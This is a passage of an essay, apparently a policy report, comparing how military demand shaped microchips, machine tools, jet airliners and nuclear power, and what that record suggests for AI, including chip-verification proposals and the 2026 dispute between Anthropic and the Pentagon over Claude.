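|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | $2.33 |

Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. The price fell by about 23 per cent each time the total number ever made doubled. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, puts the fall at 20 to 30 per cent for early semiconductors. If the government paid the average price, it bought about seven in eight of the circuits made by the end of 1964, but only about two in five of those made by the end of 1968.

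The Minuteman missile programme probably spent more on integrated circuits than Apollo, the more famous customer. The Computer History Museum's *1962* says that the Apollo computer used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, which comes to $4 million to $6 million. Minuteman's guidance contractor bought $16 million worth in 1965, about a fifth of that year's sales, according to Electronics World (1965). Apollo mattered because it bought early. By 1963 its engineers had used about 60 per cent of the integrated circuits available worldwide, according to NASA.

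Early buyers also found out which manufacturers could deliver. EEJournal reports that in 1962 the Apollo team ordered 64 circuits from Texas Instruments at $1,000 each and 200 from Fairchild at $29.10 each. Texas Instruments was building its circuits by hand, while Fairchild could ship mass-produced ones from stock within days.

Government purchases grew from $4 million in 1962 to $115 million in 1968, but the government's share fell because other customers' purchases rose from nothing to $197 million. By 1978 the government's share was down to 10 per cent, according to Mowery. Ruttan's lecture probably overstates the earlier dependence in claiming that defence-related buyers took almost 80 per cent of all semiconductors in 1960. Slomovic, using official statistics, puts the share at 48 per cent.

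The industry also had many competing suppliers. The armed forces insisted on a second source for important components, and AT&T, which had invented the transistor, licensed its patents cheaply after settling an antitrust case in 1956. Mowery notes that new firms received only 22 per cent of federal research contracts for semiconductors in 1959 but made 63 per cent of sales. Noyce likewise thought, in *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, that the military had influenced the industry much more through research that companies paid for themselves than through direct subsidy.

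By the late 1970s the armed forces had become a minor customer for chips, with awkward demands. They wanted chips that could withstand radiation and extreme temperatures, and manufacturers that would keep supplying the same chip for the whole life of a weapon. Many companies preferred civil orders. In 1979 the Pentagon started its own programme to develop faster military chips, and by 1988 its cost was approaching $1 billion. Meanwhile, military engineers increasingly had to adapt what civil industry was already making, a practice known as spin-on.

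### Numerically controlled machine tools

A numerically controlled machine tool cuts metal by following coded instructions, which early machines read from punched tape. The US Air Force wanted such machines because new aircraft needed parts with complicated curves, cut from solid metal. In 1949 it gave a contract to John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades. Parsons brought in engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

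According to the historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), few manufacturers wanted numerically controlled machine tools at first, so in the mid-1950s the Air Force paid for more than 100 and installed them in its contractors' factories. Noble estimated that the military spent at least $62 million developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959.

Noble argued that Air Force money for numerical control helped to defeat a simpler rival called record-playback, in which the machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements as he made the first part by hand, then repeated them. General Electric had built a version in the 1940s. Noble thought record-playback would have suited small workshops and left machinists in charge of their work. In his account, managers preferred numerical control partly because it let them move decisions from the shop floor to an office. The Air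 Force also backed APT, a programming language that needed a large computer, which few small firms could afford.

Engineers have a good answer to part of this. Machinists could not cut some of the Air Force's shapes accurately enough by hand, so there would have been no good first part to record. Correcting a number in a program was also easier than correcting a movement on a recording. A 1991 history by J. Francis Reintjes, a former director of the MIT laboratory, treats the design mainly as a solution to the Air Force's technical problem.

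Japanese manufacturers adopted numerical control without an air force pushing them, which counts against Noble's view that record-playback lost because of military money. But from the 1970s the Japanese company Fanuc and others sold simpler controls, based on microprocessors, that ordinary workshops could afford. This supports Noble's complaint that the Air Force had encouraged an unnecessarily expensive form of numerical control.

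In the late 1970s, more than twenty years after the Air Force's big order, only about 2 per cent of the machine tools in American metalworking were numerically controlled. American firms were strong in complex machines for aircraft factories, but Japanese firms took much of the larger market for cheap ones. In 1986 Japan agreed to limit its machine-tool exports to the United States. Military support had started the industry, but it did little to prepare American manufacturers for the larger market that came later.

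### Jet airliners

Boeing built bombers successfully but had repeatedly failed to make money from airliners. In 1952 it decided to build a jet prototype that could lead to both an airliner and a military tanker for refuelling bombers in flight. Ruttan reports that Boeing expected the prototype to cost about $16 million, but expected to pay only about $3 million itself because its Air Force contracts allowed it to charge much of its research to the government.

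The Air Force bought the tanker as the KC-135, and the airliner entered service in 1958 as the Boeing 707. The two aircraft were closely related, but American Airlines ordered thirty 707s on condition that Boeing widen the cabin, and the final fuselage was four inches wider than the tanker's.

Engines passed more easily from military to civil aircraft. The first Boeing 707s used a civil version of the engine that powered the B-52 bomber. General Electric developed an engine for the Air Force's C-5 transport and adapted it for the DC-10 airliner. It later used the core of its B-1 bomber engine in the CFM56, which it developed with the French company Snecma. The CFM56 went on to power thousands of 737s, and in 1980 the Air Force chose it to replace the old engines on its KC-135 tankers.

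The origin of the Boeing 747 is less clear. Ruttan writes that Boeing's engineers started from the military transport design that had lost the C-5 contract to Lockheed in 1965. Joe Sutter, who led the 747's design, denied this, saying that the airliner benefited from the new engines but not from the losing airframe.

Britain's de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, six years before the Boeing 707. Its engine also powered a fighter, but its airframe was not derived from a military aircraft. Metal fatigue destroyed two Comets in 1954, and the resulting delay helped Boeing take the market. The Comet supports Ruttan's view that airlines would eventually have had jets without the American armed forces, but it also shows how risky it was to develop a jet airliner for a small civil market.

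Military support lasted much longer in aviation than in microchips. According to Ruttan, military and space programmes paid for at least two-thirds of research on aircraft performance until the early 1980s. By the mid-1990s they no longer contributed much to new American airliners, because combat aircraft had become too specialised. The Air Force's newest tanker, the KC-46, is adapted from the Boeing 767 airliner.

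### When military and civil research help each other

Robin Cowan, who wrote the history of light-water reactors, later studied dual-use technology more generally with Dominique Foray. *Quandaries in the economics of dual technologies and spillovers* (Cowan and Foray, 1995) tre​ats research as a search through many possible versions of a technology. As Ruttan describes their model, military researchers look mainly at the versions most useful in war, while civil researchers look for the most profitable ones. The two searches may overlap, in which case progress on one side can encourage work on the other, and a failure to advance can hold it back.

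The overlap between military and civilian needs can shrink, as it did with aircraft. Until the 1970s both air forces and airlines wanted to fly higher and faster, so research for one often helped the other. Airlines then found that passengers would not pay enough for supersonic speed. Britain and France built only twenty Concordes, including prototypes, and airlines focused on fuel and maintenance costs instead. Air forces later paid for stealth, which airlines have no use for.

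Military and civilian needs often overlap most at the beginning, when engineers are still trying to make any version work. Every user of early microchips needed better ways to manufacture them, but only some needed protection against radiation. Technology is therefore more likely to pass from military to civilian use (spin-off) early in its life, and from civilian to military use (spin-on) once civil companies are spending more and moving faster. A 1990s Pentagon strategy, quoted in European-Security's *Dual Use Technology*, contrasted the 15 years it took to acquire a weapon system with the three or four years between generations of commercial products.

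### What makes dependence last

Suppose a company must spend *F* to develop its next civil model. Civil sales will earn a total of *M* after production costs, and military spending will cover a share *s* of *F*. The company can cover the development without military help if *M* is greater than *F*. With military help, *M* only needs to be greater than (1 − *s*) × *F*. The company depends on the military if *M* lies between those two amounts. The examples below set *F* at 100.

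| Civil earnings | Share the military covers | Cost left to the company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80% | 20 | Civil sales are enough without help |
| 30 | 80% | 20 | The company depends on the military |
| 30 | 10% | 90 | The company needs another source of money |

The size of the civil market matters because it raises *M*, and capital cost matters because it raises *F*. If military and civil customers want very different things, *s* is small, and military spending can't keep the civil product going even if it badly needs support. A civil product therefore remains dependent on the military only if its civil market is weak and military and civil requirements overlap considerably.

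Slow turnover makes it harder to recover development spending. At 8 per cent interest, a company that spends 100 on development needs to get back 126 if the money returns after three years, but 317 if it takes fifteen. Slow turnover also delays learning. In 1968 alone, chip makers produced more circuits than in all previous years combined, but at the pace of the past 20 years, doubling the number of power reactors built since 1951 would take about 130 years.

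Having more suppliers divides the same civil earnings among more firms, which can leave each with too little to pay for a new model. But competition also lowers prices and brings in customers, as it did with microchips. When only one or two suppliers remain, a government that needs their products can hardly let them fail. The Pentagon encouraged mergers after 1993, and the number of its largest contractors fell from fifteen to four in four years.

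The next table scores each American industry as it stood about twenty years after its first civil sales. A score of 0 means the condition made lasting dependence on the military unlikely, and a score of 2 means the condition made it likely.

| Condition | Integrated circuits | Numerical control | Jet airliners | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil market too small to fund new models | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
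| Military and civil needs overlap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Products change slowly | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Few suppliers | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| High capital cost | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| What happened | Civil buyers dominated within five years | Cheaper Japanese machines opened the civil market | Military research mattered for about 30 years | The state kept supporting it, mainly from civil budgets |

The scores for turnover and suppliers rest on easily checked facts, while those for market size and overlap are judgements. The middle score for the capital cost of microchips is also a judgement, since a leading chip factory now costs more than $20 billion and would score 2. Nuclear power gets 2 for its weak civil market because American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978, but France was still ordering many at the time and would score 1 or even 0.

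Adding up each column would be misleading, because a technology with high capital costs does not depend on the military if the military has little to offer it. Jet airliners fit the pattern of dependence best, because their development was expensive and slow and the armed forces were paying for engines that airlines could use. Nuclear power needed outside money even more, but a submarine reactor was a poor substitute for research on a large power station. Governments therefore supported nuclear power mostly through civil budgets and electricity bills.

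The overlap score for nuclear power is the most debatable. Anyone who looks only at fuel and reactor cores might give it 0, because naval and civil designs had diverged by the late 1970s. Stirling and Johnstone would probably give Britain 2 because of the shared workforce, but even that score would not mean the navy was keeping the power stations open.

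## What the nuclear case suggests about AI

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, politicians and company founders have often compared artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear technology, mostly to argue about how dangerous it could become. Civil and military nuclear programmes were also linked in ways that could recur with AI. The US Navy helped to settle the design of the standard power reactor. Some governments valued a civil industry partly for its military uses, civil plants gave cover to weapons work, and armed forces came to rely on civil suppliers. Events in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much of this has already happened with AI.

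### The first buyers

The American military paid for much of the early research on AI. In 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for computing research that included Marvin Minsky's AI group. It soon also funded groups at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, mostly without asking for a particular weapon. In 1971 it started a five-year programme on speech recognition, which ended with a Carnegie Mellon system that could recognise about 1,000 words.

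DARPA's biggest attempt to steer AI research was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. It was meant to produce a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Much of the software consisted of rules that programmers collected from human experts. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman concluded in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that the programme fell well short of the machine intelligence it had aimed for.

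An early military buyer probably cannot always fix a technology's design, since today's AI systems are neural networks rather than such rules. A neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training. The Office of Naval Research funded an early neural network in the 1950s, but the idea then fell out of favour for decades. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who kept working on it, moved to Canada in 1987 partly to avoid taking Pentagon money.

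In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. They had trained it in under a week on two Nvidia graphics cards, which cost about $500 each and were made for video games. Graphics chips do many simple calculations at once, which suits both games and neural networks. Gamers had been paying Nvidia to improve these chips since the 1990s, so they funded the development of AI hardware in roughly the way the navy funded the development of light-water reactors.

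Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also have commercial origins. Google researchers published the models' basic design, the transformer, in 2017 and tested it on translation. OpenAI built its first models on that design, and its rules prohibited military use until January 2024.

The military still funded work throughout this history. DARPA's predecessor paid for computer graphics research in Utah in the 1960s, and DARPA helped fund a Stanford project whose leader went on to run Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips. Google's researchers scored their translations with a test that IBM had developed partly with DARPA's support. But this work contributed to a shared stock of methods, and none of it gave one design a head start comparable to the one Shippingport gave the pressurised-water reactor.

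The cost of trying an alternative explains much of the difference. Nobody could find out how good a rival reactor was without building one, whereas Hinton's students could test their idea with about $1,000 worth of graphics cards. That advantage has since shrunk, because companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a leading model. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they suit the available chips. AI may well be locked in to the transformer and the graphics chip, but as a result of commercial demand.

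Armed forces now adapt the technology those buyers paid for. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using a version called Claude Gov, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The differences the court described concern safeguards. On the commercial version, Anthropic can detect use it considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each request, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

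### Private money and security arguments

The Pentagon is a small customer for AI by commercial standards. In mid-2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Spending | Period | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreements with four AI companies, at most | From mid-2025 | 0.8 |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems | 2026 financial year | 13.4 |
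| Nvidia's sales | Year to January 2026 | About 215 |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2025 | About 400 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Most of the Pentagon's request was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, while Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses. Still, if the Pentagon had spent the whole $0.8 billion in one year, that would have been 0.2 per cent of what the four technology companies invested. By contrast, the American government bought every integrated circuit on the market in 1962.

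Governments nevertheless talk about civil AI as a security asset. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside energy and water. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed agreements that would give the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. This resembles the British idea of 1958 that civil power stations could serve as an "insurance" source of plutonium. As with the power stations, a government may want a claim on existing data centres even if they were built for other reasons.

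In July 2025, the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private data centres. They included Oak Ridge and Paducah, where the government once enriched uranium for bombs, and Savannah River, where it still extracts tritium. The department offered land and access to power, and expected developers to provide most of the funding.

Companies use the security argument as well. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, OpenAI said the project would help protect the United States and its allies. That November OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a government guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for chips, then withdrew the remark after an outcry. The president's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout. A company's appeal to national security, like the one Rolls-Royce made in 2017, is weak evidence of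 what governments will do.

Chip factories are a much better match for the nuclear case. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and China claims Taiwan, so in 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion to subsidise factories in the United States. In 2024 China set up its third state chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion).

In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel for $8.9 billion. More than a third of that money came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel was losing money, had few outside customers for its factories and was the only American company trying to make the most advanced chips. In other industries, high costs, few suppliers and a weak civil market made lasting dependence likely.

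Developers of AI models do not meet those conditions, because private customers and investors provide far more of their money than any defence ministry does. That could change if sales failed to cover the cost of the data centres. A government that had come to rely on two or three such companies would then find it hard to let them close. But security policy has sometimes reduced the industry's income. Chip makers have lost orders because the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, though it has relaxed the rules for some of them.

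### What inspectors could see

IAEA inspectors can learn a lot about a nuclear programme from its uranium, its plutonium and the plants that handle them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states accept inspections of some dual-use technologies and not others. They start from the premise that inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but the more they see, the more of the host's other secrets they may learn.

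Two features of a technology determine how severe this trade-off is. "Distinguishability" is how easily an outsider can tell military from civil use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how engineers develop it, where and how a state deploys it, and how quickly someone could convert it. "Integration" is how widely armed forces and the civil economy use the technology. Showing inspectors a widely used technology is dangerous because they also learn about everything else that depends on it.

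Vaynman and Volpe applied these tests to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They counted some more than once because the technology changed over time, which brought the total to 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. Agreements face few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships. States watch from outside or limit inspections. |
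| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Close inspection is necessary and tolerable. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Agreements nearly always fail. |

Rockets show that a technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans demanded extensive inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads. The two countries could now tell them apart by satellite, and they agreed limits that did not require inspectors.

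Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, and they expect AI to be one of them. Their forecast is an extrapolation, because none of their 29 cases closely resembles an AI chip. They left out components such as microprocessors, partly because states have had little reason to limit them. Five cases are also too few to be a firm basis for a rule. The only agreement they found in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no effective verification system.

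They scored nuclear technology as a single item and AI only in general terms. When their tests are applied to more specific items, the results vary more.

| Object | Telling military from civil use | Range of uses | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactor | Fairly easy, since weapon-grade plutonium requires frequent shutdowns | Narrow | Shutdowns and used fuel |
| Enrichment plant | Hard from outside, since the same centrifuges serve both | Narrow | How far the plant enriches its uranium |
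| AI chips | Hard, since the same chip serves both | Wide | How many there are, where they are, and perhaps what they train |
| Model weights | Very hard, since they are a file | Very wide | Very little once copies exist |

Anthropic's position in 2026 shows how hard it is to inspect the use of a model. Its contract terms barred the Defense Department from certain uses of Claude, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not technically enforce them or directly see what the department was doing. A foreign inspector would have less access than the company that made the model. Looking at the weights would not help much either. At a hearing, one appeals judge called the model "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

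Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states make rules about what others do with AI and give up on limiting who has it. They accept the drawback that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### Chips as fissile material

Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to fissile material. They are physical objects that inspectors could count, and very few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces nearly all the leading AI chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town and are harder to hide than a centrifuge hall. Some of their owners have signed contracts with nuclear plants to help meet this demand.

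Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later take a random sample of chips and check whether the snapshots fit the training runs that the owner had declared. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 300 chips, their chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 is

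1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Under Shavit's method, inspectors could probably check what AI models a country had trained by examining a fairly small sample of its chips, provided that every chip is on their list. But chip makers sell millions a year, and nobody has a complete record of where they went. The IAEA has the same problem with undeclared nuclear plants. The method would also reveal only what a country had trained, so it wouldn't detect an army using a permitted model for forbidden purposes.

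Plutonium keeps for thousands of years, which is why the nuclear powers could stop making it. Chips are more like tritium, because they lose their value within a few years as faster ones appear, and a state that wants to keep up needs a continuing supply. That gives the countries that make chips lasting influence over those that do not.

Progress in software has the opposite effect. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 160 in four years. The plutonium needed for a bomb has fallen far less, from about 6 kilograms in the one dropped on Nagasaki to perhaps 4 in a modern warhead. The IAEA can work with a fixed "significant quantity", but a limit on chips would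 have to fall constantly to keep the same models out of reach.

The most important difference between plutonium and an AI model is that the model can be copied. A state that wants ten bombs needs ten times as much material as it would for one, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can make a thousand copies for almost nothing. Each copy still needs chips to run on, though far fewer than it took to train the model. Several companies also publish their weights for anyone to download. Controls on chips can therefore slow the training of new models but can do little about those already in circulation.

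### Maven and the dispute over Claude

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. Google worked on it at first, but thousands of employees protested and the company let its contract lapse. Palantir, a data company, later built the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, and Claude became part of it.

Early in the 2026 American and Israeli war on Iran, sources told the Washington Post that Maven, which included Claude, was supplying targets in real time and ranking them by priority, according to Capital Brief. Newsweek reported in November that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The military confirmed that it was using AI but said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

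One strike in the campaign killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

By the time the war began, the government had ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The department was making the same demand of four leading companies, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

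At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The California court pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because together they treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

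Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the military. Hegseth barred defence contractors from any commercial dealings with the company and wrote that the armed forces would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. It soon added limits on surveillance after staff and the public protested, according to Scientific American.

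The department's best argument, made in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), is that a supplier inserts itself into the chain of command when it restricts lawful uses of its product. An army can't plan an operation if a supplier may object to a lawful use of something the army depends on. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise argued that a company is free to decline the government's business but not to keep control over lawful uses of a critical product.

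Amodei replied that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Anthropic also argued that its models were not reliable enough to choose human targets on their own, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. It repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. Lin noted that officials had dropped their main technical charge, which was that Anthropic had a back door into Claude. She also noted that the department remained free to buy from someone else.

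In September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, finding "ample support" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, the company asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling threatened all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

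### Who had the leverage

Before the dispute, the Pentagon relied on Claude alone for its classified work, which its technology chief, Emil Michael, called a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 10 September, Michael said, the department had replaced Claude in Maven and in about 90 per cent of its classified systems overall. By early October, it had reportedly stopped using Claude altogether (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

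The change took just over seven months, during a war. That was longer than the six months Trump had allowed, but replacing Rolls-Royce as the maker of Britain's submarine reactors would take well over a decade. Several companies sell AI models that can do similar work, and switching between them doesn't require a new factory. Michael said soldiers preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, but he was the official in charge of the change and was unlikely to say otherwise.

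Anthropic could afford to refuse because the military was a small customer. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026. The ban on contractors was a much greater threat. Anthropic told the appeals court that the ban could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

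A nuclear supplier usually has few other buyers, and its government has few other sellers, so neither can easily end the relationship. In the AI case both could, and the government's real leverage came from its legal powers over the rest of the economy. The outcome might be different if one company had a model far ahead of all the others. Lin noted that while the government was defending the designation in court, it was also discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas.

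### The case for and against the analogy

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made one of the fullest cases for the nuclear comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to building AI far more capable than people would frighten its rivals into sabotaging the project, and that the threat of sabotage could deter all of them from racing ahead. They also want governments to track AI chips as they track fissile material.

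Defenders of the analogy can also point out that nuclear inspection once seemed unlikely. The American advisers of 1946 thought that inspection alone could never keep civil and military work apart. States nevertheless accepted inspection in hundreds of civil plants, and very few countries have built bombs. In a 2023 study of the nuclear record's lessons for AI treaties, Mauricio Baker concluded that checking compliance could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms control if governments prepared early.

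The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the nuclear comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did. They think attempts to restrict it to a few trusted owners would fail, and would also concentrate power and leave everyone else less prepared when the restrictions broke down. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like the combustion engine than like any single weapon, because armies will use it for everything from logistics to targeting.

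Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are looking at different stages of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues focus mainly on building the most advanced models, which still requires scarce chips in large, visible buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on what people do with models once they have them. The nuclear record offers almost no guidance on that stage, because it involves no technology that millions of people could download.

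The deterrence part of the argument is weaker. To deter rivals by threatening sabotage, a state has to know how far along they are and be able to set them back. Israel and the United States were able to find and bomb Iran's enrichment plants, but inspectors still do not know where its uranium is. A model's weights are easier to move than uranium, and a developer can keep copies in several countries. Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips, which are expensive and slow to replace, but the owner could carry on elsewhere with the same model.
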